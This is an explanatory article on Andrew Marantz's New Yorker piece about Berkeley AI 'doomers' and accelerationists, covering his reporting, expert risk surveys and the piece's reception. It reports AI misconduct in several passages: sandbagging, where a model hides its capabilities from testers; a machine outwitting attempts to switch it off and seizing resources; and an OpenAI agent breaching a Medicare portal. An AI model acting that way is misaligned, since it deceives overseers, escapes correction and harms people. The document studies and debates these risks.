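# Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers": the New Yorker article, its picture of the AI debate and its reception

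## Who is Andrew Marantz, and what did he publish about AI in March 2024?

Andrew Marantz is a staff writer at The New Yorker, which published his article "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" online on 11 March 2024. The article describes a circle of people, mostly in Berkeley, California, who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and their opponents, who want to build AI as fast as possible. Many of those who fear AI work in *AI safety*, the research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, including human extinction. The article appeared in the print issue of 18 March under the title "O.K., Doomer". *Doomer* is an informal, often mocking term for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and the title plays on "OK boomer", a retort that young people make to their elders.

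Marantz has worked at The New Yorker since 2011, according to PEN America's short biography, *Andrew Marantz*. Before he wrote about AI, he was best known for *Antisocial: Online Extremists, Techno-Utopians, and the Hijacking of the American Conversation* (2019), which The New York Times and Publishers Weekly both named one of the best books of the year. Like his article on AI, the book is about an internet subculture, and he spent years with its members to report it.

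### *Antisocial* and how he reported it

The book follows two groups. The "techno-utopians" of the subtitle are the founders of social media companies, who expected open networks to make the world freer and more tolerant. In Penguin Random House's (2020) summary, the "gate crashers" are the conspiracists, white supremacists and nihilist trolls who learned to use those networks for their own ends. According to a review in The Nation, Marantz's central charge is that the platform owners had become the "new gatekeepers" of public debate and never understood the responsibility that came with displacing the old media. The sociologist Paul Starr, who reviewed the book for The American Prospect, identifies its thesis as the line "To change how we talk is to change who we are." Marantz borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's idea that a society has a "moral vocabulary", and argues that online extremists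 had shifted America's.

A platform's algorithm promotes posts that hold users' attention, and a share in disgust counts as much as a share in admiration, so messages that arouse strong emotion spread furthest. In Salon's *Trolls have taken over our democracy. Silicon Valley helped* (2019), an interview with Amanda Marcotte, Marantz compared this to natural selection. The New York Times promises news that is "fit to print", meaning appropriate, but an idea on social media is fit only in Darwin's sense, meaning that it survives if it reproduces, however nasty it is.

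In a 2019 public-radio interview, Fresh Air's *How Internet Trolls And Online Extremists Are 'Hijacking' American Politics*, Marantz described watching this happen from the living room of Mike Cernovich, a lawyer and seller of nutritional supplements who in 2016 wanted voters to think Hillary Clinton was gravely ill. Cernovich based the claim on an odd blink in a video and some gaps in her public schedule. He would start a livestream, and he and about a thousand devoted fans would choose a hashtag. They then all posted it on Twitter at the same moment, with suggestive images, until it trended and journalists saw it. The rumour spread from the Drudge Report to Fox News and then CNN. Marantz said he could almost open the next morning's newspaper and recognise a story he had seen Cernovich plant.

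Getting this kind of access took a long time. Starr dates the start of the reporting to 2014 and 2015, and Berkeley Talks' *Author Andrew Marantz on the hijacking of the American conversation* puts his time among the trolls at three years. Marantz told Salon that the way to understand such people is to stay around "for long enough that they forget you're there". He gave the example of free speech, which his subjects defended in the abstract in principled-sounding language. After months with them, he concluded that they used it as a weapon and would pick up another if it worked better.

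Marantz begins the book with about fifty pages on the DeploraBall, a party for Donald Trump's online supporters on the eve of the 2017 inauguration, and then traces how the guests came to be there. One of these histories is that of Mike Enoch, founder of the white-nationalist blog The Right Stuff. Online activists exposed him as Mike Peinovich, a man from the liberal New Jersey suburbs with a Jewish wife and an adopted biracial brother. Marantz wrote to him and to a second address under the same name, which turned out to be his father's, and so learned the family's story. Marantz also gained access to the discussion site Reddit. Starr retells a scene from October 2017 in which Reddit employees sat around a table eating snacks and chose 109 forums to ban that day.

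Such reporting risks giving attention to people who depend on it. Marantz told Fresh Air that he had lost a good deal of sleep over this. He left out any person or event he did not consider newsworthy enough, which excluded most of what he saw. He kept the rest because he thought readers who refuse to look at the fringe cannot protect themselves against its tricks. He did not write neutrally about the alt-right, and Starr quotes him calling it "a racist movement full of creeps and liars".

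Reviewers admired the reporting but had doubts about the explanation. Max Read, in Bookforum's *Troll Call*, called Marantz one of the best reporters on this beat, but thought the profiles mainly revealed how little their subjects mattered as individuals. He wanted to know who was paying them. The Nation's critic argued that the close attention to personalities hid the platforms' ownership and profit motives. Starr wanted an account of Fox and Breitbart, the big right-wing media organisations, and was not persuaded that the extremists had changed who Americans are. These different complaints all concern the drawbacks of explaining a movement through its characters, which can show how a belief takes hold of someone and how it spreads, but leaves less room for money and institutions.

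Marantz told Salon that people get stuck choosing between optimism and pessimism, and that he preferred to think in terms of "contingency", another idea he borrowed from Rorty. On this view, nobody knows what will happen, and progress comes only if people work for it. He was talking about democracy and the internet, but the idea bears more directly on his AI article than his writing about trolls does, because the people he wrote about five years later had sorted themselves into camps by their optimism or pessimism about AI.

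### Why AI risk was in the news

By March 2024 the general public had been paying attention to AI for less than a year and a half. AI software had recommended films, filtered spam and scanned medical images for years with relatively little public or political interest, as The New York Review of Books points out. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that converses in ordinary language and that anyone could try.

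Warnings of extinction reached a mass audience soon afterwards. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* traces their rise through open letters calling for a pause in research and interviews on the television programme 60 Minutes. The piece is critical of the doomers, but it allows that they may have reached their conclusions in good faith and complains that others were exploiting them.

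Then came a crisis at OpenAI itself. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the ground that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Some of the directors who removed him had ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, AI safety among them. Much of the press therefore took the affair for a fight between caution and speed, although the board had given no dispute over safety as its reason. For a magazine writer, the episode made a fairly obscure set of beliefs look like something that could decide who ran the best-known AI company in the world. (Marantz came back to Altman himself in a long investigation with Ronan Farrow, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and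 Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast episode.)

### What the article contains

On the day the article went online, Agustín Covarrubias posted a link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Covarrubias, 2024), the forum post, listed the article's subjects as AI safety, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism here refers to the *rationalist community*, a subculture that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well, and has little to do with the philosophical school of Descartes. The community was debating the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT existed.

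*New Yorker article on AI debate*, a blog post from September 2024, describes a subculture of AI researchers, most of them in Berkeley, who argue over whether "AI will elevate or exterminate humanity". The pessimists go by "AI safetyists", "decelerationists" or, when they feel gloomier, "AI doomers". Their opponents are the "techno-optimists" and the "effective accelerationists". *Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement holding that AI should be developed as fast as possible because its benefits outweigh its risks. Its adherents in the article look forward to interstellar travel and the end of disease, and they dismiss "all the hand-wringing about existential risk" as "a kind of mass hysteria". An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

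"Mass hysteria" is a psychological explanation for the fear. It doesn't show where the reasoning behind the fear goes wrong, and people could use it to dismiss a correct warning as easily as a false one.

The article explains some of the subculture's vocabulary. The best-known term is *p(doom)*, a person's subjective estimate of the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity. The notation comes from probability theory, where p(X) stands for the probability of X, so a p(doom) of 0.1 means a one in ten chance. People in these circles ask each other for their p(doom) in conversation, but two people who give the same figure may have quite different disasters or dates in mind.

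Another term is *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, which means a machine that can do any cognitive task a person can. The blogger reports that safetyists asked for their p(doom) commonly answer that it is the moment AI reaches AGI. That can't be quite right, since p(doom) is a probability. The blogger has probably confused how likely the catastrophe is with when the danger begins. AGI matters to both questions, because many worriers expect the danger to become acute once machines match and then surpass people.

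*Alignment*, the technical side of the worry, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In a passage the blogger quotes, Marantz describes the aim as making sure that superintelligent machines, ones more capable than any human, are "aligned with our interests" before anyone builds them. On this account, the machines are much less dangerous if people solve alignment before building them.

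Marantz writes that "a few hundred people" were working full time to prevent an AI catastrophe, some by advising governments and companies on policy and others on technical problems. The figure is for early 2024 and excludes people who shared the worry but did something else for a living.

Neither Covarrubias nor the blogger mentions *AI ethics*, the work on harms that AI causes now or will soon cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and labour abuses. People in that field often criticise AI companies without being doomers, so they fit neither of the blogger's groups.

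These accounts name few people. Katja Grace's connection to the article can be confirmed, because her own *Media* page lists it as press coverage. The page covers "Katja or her work", so it doesn't show whether Marantz portrays her at length or only cites her research. Grace co-founded AI Impacts and is its lead researcher. The project, based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies when human-level AI might arrive and how it would affect the world. She is best known for surveys that ask AI experts for their forecasts. The 2023 survey drew on about 2,700 AI researchers, and in early 2024 headlines in New Scientist, Semafor and elsewhere cited its figure of a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. That figure is in effect a p(doom) for the profession. Even if one doubts the number, the survey suggests that the question had spread well beyond Berkeley.

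The other is Paul Crowley, who is mentioned in the article and published a response to it. Covarrubias sums up most of his criticism as a concern that Marantz focuses on the people he interviewed rather than the ideas under discussion. Read and The Nation's critic had said something similar about *Antisocial*, but the objection is stronger here. Hardly any reader of that book needed to be persuaded that white nationalism was wrong, so a writer could reasonably focus on how people came to believe in it. Whether advanced AI threatens human survival is an open question, and knowing how the people who fear it live and talk does not answer it.

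## What do the two camps believe, and do they describe the whole debate?

Both camps expect machines to become more intelligent than people, and both think this would matter more than any earlier invention. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the AI podcast The Last Invention, traces both camps to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists that formed in the 1980s. Its members discussed colonies on Mars, radical life extension and freezing their heads for later revival. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined their mailing list at about fifteen. In his twenties he gave talks at conferences and technology companies, arguing that nothing mattered more than building a superintelligence. He later decided that nobody would be able to control such a machine, and he now campaigns to stop people from building one.

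### Why Yudkowsky thinks smarter machines would kill us

Yudkowsky's argument starts from what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Intelligence produces technology, and AI is a technology, so an AI that was good enough at programming could rewrite its own code, become smarter, and use the extra intelligence to rewrite it again. Yudkowsky was explaining this idea to audiences around 2001, when he thought it was good news.

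His view of the machine's goals changed. He expects it to pursue some goal, without hating people, and to achieve the most of that goal when "all the atoms are being used for things that are not running humans". The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole Earth to make them. The goal can be dangerous without being malicious, because a powerful enough system will take even a modest difference from what people want to an extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". People normally deal with bad software by switching it off and fixing it, but that stops working once the software can outwit them.

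Yudkowsky also doesn't expect a point when everyone agrees it is time to worry, and thinks people will ignore the problem until it is far too late. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and as the title suggests, they want a worldwide halt, not just better behaviour from one company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also concludes that a halt would have to include every relevant company and government. Soares still considers himself a techno-optimist. He favours nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets, but not superintelligence.

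The argument depends heavily on how suddenly the dangers arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks they will not be sudden, so people will have time to change course. If he is right, engineers can find and correct wrong goals in weak systems before they build strong ones. The argument also depends on the machine pursuing its goal without limit. Yudkowsky doesn't need to assume that it lusts for power, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

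### What AI researchers thought

The AI Impacts surveys are the best-known evidence on how many specialists share the worry. The newest published edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025, but respondents answered in October 2023, so it doesn't show what researchers think now. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied.

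Nearly all of them answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist, respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, but the mean was 14 per cent in 2022.

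Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions. The main version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second added a limit of a hundred years, and the third asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. The median was 10 per cent for the question about control and 5 per cent for the other two. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But different people answered each version, and their answers differed less than the medians suggest. On the control question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent on the main one. Because people answer in round numbers, a small shift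 like this can double the median.

The disagreement among respondents is more informative than the median answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the researchers' answers to the main question with those of 241 AI models. The middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The researchers also did not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group put at least a 5 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome.

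The survey also covered some steps of Yudkowsky's argument. The median respondent gave the case for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents rated how likely some advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacks the poll and links it to effective altruism's preoccupation with AI as an existential threat. Only 15 per cent of those invited replied, and worried people may have been keener to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the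 answers were quick guesses. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasting, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

### Why accelerationists think delay kills

Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as "Beff Jezos", is the best-known voice of effective accelerationism. *The Accelerationists*, an episode of The Last Invention in which he appears, describes the movement's belief that speeding up AI is "morally necessary" and humanity's best chance to transcend its limits.

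Accelerationists expect AI to bring rapid scientific progress that will solve humanity's great problems, including disease. They argue that people who could have benefited will die while they wait, so anyone who slows AI shares the blame for those deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-created the early web browser Mosaic, has made this moral claim most harshly. In a column for Prospect, the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman quotes Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which accuses advocates of "tech ethics" and "risk management" of a nihilistic wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

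Andreessen sees the fear of AI as part of a longer history of hostility to his industry. He told Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that outsiders dismissed technology as trivial for his first fifteen or twenty years in the field, then began calling it "pure evil". He invests in technology companies for a living, and the interviewer admits to being wary of venture capitalists who promote their own holdings. That financial interest is a reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them false.

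Accelerationists also object that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and a start-up may not be able to. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who want more regulation, make the same point. *AI Risks*, their October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would probably preserve their lead. Schneier and Sanders conclude that governments should constrain corporate power and build a public alternative to commercial AI. The danger to competition therefore matters in deciding which rules to write, but it supports having none only if every possible rule favours the incumbents.

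### Where they disagree

Much of the quarrel is about facts, including how likely AI is to cause extinction and how much a delay would reduce that risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion now alive. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is the most an accelerationist could hope for, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. By this rough arithmetic, and counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and thinks a year of safety work would remove a fifth of it should therefore accept the delay. If the risk is only 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, even removing all of it would not justify waiting a year.

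Counting future generations makes a much smaller reduction in risk worth a year's delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing and the delay would not. Accelerationists also appeal to the people of the future, as Zuckerman notes. To be consistent, they have to hold either that the risk is close to zero or that delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. Andreessen's rhetoric about his opponents' love of death doesn't support either of these factual claims.

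The camps also differ in their values. They disagree over who should decide, since a worldwide halt needs governments with the power to enforce it, and Andreessen rejects much milder restraints. They also disagree over what would count as survival. Max More, a co-founder of the Extropians, wanted people to merge with AI and become "something posthuman". Someone with that ambition would not necessarily see the end of humanity in its present form as a loss.

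### Other maps of the debate

Schneier and Sanders divide the debate into three factions. Their "doomsayers" are the AI safety people, including the pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The "reformers" work on AI ethics, and point to racist policing, software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. The "warriors" talk about national security and an arms race with China. Accelerationists have no faction of their own, though the investor Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate technology appears among the warriors as an example of moguls resisting regulation.

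This map sorts people by the power and money they want to shift, and it includes two large groups that a division into doomers and accelerationists leaves out. It is less fair to the doomsayers. The essay brings up Elon Musk's reported wish to limit the vote to parents, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Schneier and Sanders also treat extinction as a worry about the far future. That was already doubtful in 2023, and people who worry about extinction don't talk about it that way now.

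Zuckerman accepts that there are two camps but thinks they are too much alike. He places both under "TESCREAL", an acronym that the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The history of the Extropians supports his view that the camps share an origin. But a shared origin doesn't show that both are wrong, and Yudkowsky's change of mind suggests that people can start from the same hopes and reach opposite conclusions by argument. Zuckerman also describes the fear loosely. He writes of AIs deciding to eliminate humanity to gain power or protect the environment, whereas in Yudkowsky's account people die as a side effect.

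Zuckerman would rather discuss whose knowledge goes into AI. He cites a Washington Post analysis of text from 15 million websites that developers had used to train AI models. Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers were among the leading sources, so the models learned mostly from what rich countries write about themselves. Neither doomers nor accelerationists offer much help with this problem.

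The political scientist Henry Farrell complains that the quarrel between the camps crowds out other problems. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries", referring to the rebellious artificial servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Schneier and Sanders apply the line to monopolistic companies. Korman (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, he argued that the real danger was mundane and that the AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" was making it worse.

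Among experts, at least, one concern doesn't seem to drive out the other. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of researchers thought AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of worsening inequality. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, they gave five of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The five include inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Farrell could reply that legislators and newspapers can attend to fewer worries at once than an expert filling in a form, and neither study measures that.

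*The Last Invention* adds a group called the "scouts", who want society to prepare for advanced AI. People can hold that position whether their p(doom) is high or low, so it is hard to place on a line between the two camps.

### The lines in late 2026

By 2026 many of the people worried about AI were building it. In July, 1,171 employees of companies making the most advanced AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI could create "a dramatically better future", and asked the US government to support international work on tools that could slow the automation of AI research if necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They expressed hopes that an accelerationist could share and fears that a doomer could share, but they were asking for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate halt.

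In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By contrast, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed, and Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) describes the publicity around Coxon as apparently coordinated. Coxon had denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said executives expressed more of it in private than to the press.

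Opinion outside the companies also leaned towards caution. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the American public thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. It also reports that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that President Trump was resisting it because he feared China would gain an advantage. This is the warriors' argument, which doesn't depend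 on AI's medical benefits.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is hard to place in either camp. In September the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considered such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser, but a line above his letter described the dangers of AI as real. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonourable.

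On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", in the words of its subtitle. He criticises "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Four days later, in an interview with Pinker titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asked where such precise-sounding odds come from. The question is fair, given how much the answers in the AI Impacts survey varied, but it counts equally against anyone who is sure that the risk is negligible.

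Pinker's distinction matters in practice because a person can reject the extinction scenarios and still think an AI company is behaving dangerously. Korman's complaint about the Medicare breach is this kind of criticism. A safety researcher could object to a company because it races to build dangerous systems, while an accelerationist could object to the same company because it keeps warning the public about them.

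## How did readers and the people portrayed respond?

The only known published responses to Marantz's article are a forum post from the day it appeared, a reply by one of the people in it, a letter to the magazine, a blog post six months later and a remark in an interview about a different article. These are too few to show what most readers thought or whether the article changed anyone's mind.

### Whether it was fair

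Covarrubias, who posted the link on the Effective Altruism Forum, sounded relieved. He called the article "surprisingly good" and said it seemed "honest, balanced, and even funny". He thought Marantz took no position on AI safety but still showed the field in a good light. Forum members gave the post a score of 66 and left no comments.

The "surprisingly" reflects rationalists' experience with earlier coverage. Many of them resented Cade Metz's New York Times article about Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog. Zack M. Davis, a writer from the rationalist community, questioned Metz about it in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said he had tried hard to give an accurate picture and felt he had succeeded. Davis disagreed. He expected Metz to reply that everyone hates being reported on, so he pointed out that The New Yorker had also covered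 their "little subculture", in a 2020 article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus and in Marantz's. He and others he had talked to thought both were much fairer.

The comparison is more useful than praise alone because it shows that the community doesn't dislike all coverage of itself. But people notice errors in a portrait of themselves more easily than they notice what a kind portrait leaves out, and it is easy to improve on an article they resented.

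The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, lists Marantz's article on its website without comment, as Grace does on hers. No other response from Grace or Yudkowsky has come to light, and no response at all from an accelerationist. The people who called the article balanced were therefore all on the safety side or close to it, and it is unknown whether the accelerationists it portrays would agree.

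### People and ideas

Paul Crowley was less satisfied, complaining that Marantz dwells on people more than ideas. His own post has not turned up, and the complaint is known only from Covarrubias's one-sentence summary, so it is unclear which ideas he thought Marantz had neglected.

The article does contain some technical discussion. In one scene at a house, two computer scientists named Daniel debate "capabilities elicitation", or whether an AI model is showing its testers everything it can do, and "sandbagging", when a model makes itself look weaker than it is. Marantz explains both terms in a few words. Meanwhile, another guest unfolds a lawn chair in the middle of the living room, closes his eyes for a while, folds the chair up again and leaves without speaking. Readers learn that the debate exists, but they may well remember this guest better than the debate.

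A treatment of the ideas would have to test the premises behind Yudkowsky's fear. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defends them in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). He argues that people could build a machine far more capable than themselves, because evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error and he thinks it would be bizarre if that had happened to find the best possible design. He uses two claims to argue that such a machine's goals could be dangerous. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which is also part of Yudkowsky's argument, is that some things are useful for almost any goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a machine that intelligent would work out that killing people to make paperclips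 is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because the machine need not share the values by which people judge the killing wrong.

These premises could be true even if someone accepts them because all their friends do. But most readers can't check the technical work themselves and have to rely on the judgement of the people involved, which makes those people's lives relevant. Agreement among ten researchers on a p(doom) of 50 per cent is some evidence if they reached it separately, but it may be closer to one opinion repeated ten times if they have the same friends, funders and favourite blogs. A reporter who spends time in their houses can find out about these ties, which readers probably couldn't discover from the researchers' papers.

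Karen Hao, who has reported on AI since about 2018, has a different reason for writing about people. Two weeks after Marantz's article appeared, she told Hanna and Bender (2024) in the podcast episode *How LLMs Are Breaking the News* that many journalists still think their subject is the technology, when "you're actually covering the people behind it and the money". She was talking about AI journalism in general, and had in mind both the people who develop AI and those who live with the consequences. Marantz's Berkeley circle overlaps only partly with either group.

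Hao also told a story that supports Crowley. When Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others, the news coverage kept mentioning the paper, and Hao wondered what was in it. She got a copy and published a summary within a day. The paper was a sober synthesis of existing research with nothing obviously damning in it, which made Google's alarm more striking. People had to know what was in the paper to judge how the company had behaved.

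People in AI safety also use psychology to explain their opponents' views. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists have mocked science fiction so often that they have convinced themselves AI safety is silly. He also suggests that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to grasp a danger that would kill everyone alike. He calls this speculation and offers it only after arguing that the risk is real, which is the right order. But his explanation also depends on his claim that these ethicists have no good counterarguments. His main evidence for that claim is that the ones he has heard, including those in a panel debate with the ethicist Virginia Dignum, were unconvincing.

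The dispute between Alexander and Pinker in autumn 2026 was also partly about personal attacks. By Alexander's account, he had accused Pinker of making them, and Pinker answered that he had mainly given reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

### The missing ethicists

In a letter that The New Yorker printed in its issue of 8 April 2024, Dan Turkel objected that the article had left out AI ethicists, who study the harm that existing systems do. His examples were fairness metrics, predictive policing and software that alerts schools to pupils who may drop out.

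A fairness metric measures whether a system treats different groups equally. There are several such metrics, and they can conflict. Suppose a school district uses software to predict which pupils will drop out. It has two groups of 1,000 pupils, and 300 of the first group and 100 of the second will drop out. The software catches 80 per cent of the future dropouts in each group, and two-thirds of its warnings are correct in each, so the groups are equal by both measures. But it also wrongly flags 120 of the 700 pupils in the first group who would have finished school, or 17 per cent, and only 40 of the 900 in the second, or 4 per cent. As long as the software raises some false alarms and the groups drop out at different rates, all three measures can't be equal. Somebody has to choose between them, and that choice affects pupils now.

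Another problem with predictive policing is that the software forecasts crime from police records, which partly reflect where officers were already patrolling. If the software sends officers back to the same streets, they will record more crime there, which appears to confirm the forecast.

Turkel's complaint isn't true of everyone in the field, because Marantz quotes Gebru. She told him that the same people alternate between selling utopia and selling doom, and that the billionaires behind AI fund them all. But she was criticizing the two camps, and readers wouldn't learn from the quote what AI ethicists work on. A portrait of a subculture can reasonably leave out research done elsewhere, but the omission matters for the many readers who will have taken this one as a guide to the AI debate.

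AI ethics and AI safety researchers were already on bad terms. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who quotes him and says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, attributes the conflict to competition for attention and money. Ethicists complain that talk of extinction "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

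They would be right if the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, because attention to extinction would then leave less for biased software. But fear of one danger can also get people interested in the whole subject, and if interest grows enough, both fields will get more attention.

Häggström cites two early studies, and both suggest that attention to AI risk increases support for AI ethics. Grunewald (2023) tracked attention and funding for AI ethics after the open letters on AI risk in the spring of 2023, and found a substantial increase over the rest of the year. The letters may not have caused it, because OpenAI released GPT-4 at about the same time, which drew attention to AI of every kind, and ethics might have gained even more without the warnings of extinction. Friedrich (2023) avoided that problem with an experiment, in which people who had first encountered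 AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems. But participants didn't have to give anything up to express that support, whereas the two subjects compete for space within a single article, so Turkel could accept both findings and still object to Marantz's article.

Häggström began his essay expecting to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, for example, considers superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said in the same sentence that people must urgently confront those too. The asymmetry does reflect poorly on the ethicists' civility. But it is also to be expected if the ethicists were right that the other side was getting the attention, since that side would then have had little reason to complain.

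How much attention extinction deserves depends on whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Money spent on the risk is wasted if she is right, but persuading people to stop talking about it could be disastrous if she is wrong. Turkel's objection is therefore tied to Crowley's, because a reader can't decide how much space extinction deserves without examining the arguments for it.

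Häggström wants the two fields to unite against the accelerationists, though he knows that others would divide the camps differently. In a public debate in June 2023, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together against the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Torres puts safety and accelerationism on the same side, and predicts that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström once found this absurd, but he now concedes it has some support, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction and continued racing.

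He supports the alliance he prefers with an argument that Scott Alexander made two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had already found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, though its makers had tried to prevent this. Alexander concluded that the companies could not control their own products, and that until they could, neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor the people who wanted to survive it would get what they wanted. This is a good argument about systems that don't work as intended, but it doesn't cover Turkel's example of predictive policing, where the software may be doing exactly what the police department bought it to do.

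In September 2026 some writers on the left proposed concern about corporate power as the common ground. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely treats mass disruption of work and threats to security as parts of one problem, which society can manage only by taking on the AI industry. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* similarly argues that ruthless private companies should not have such power over the future, because AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

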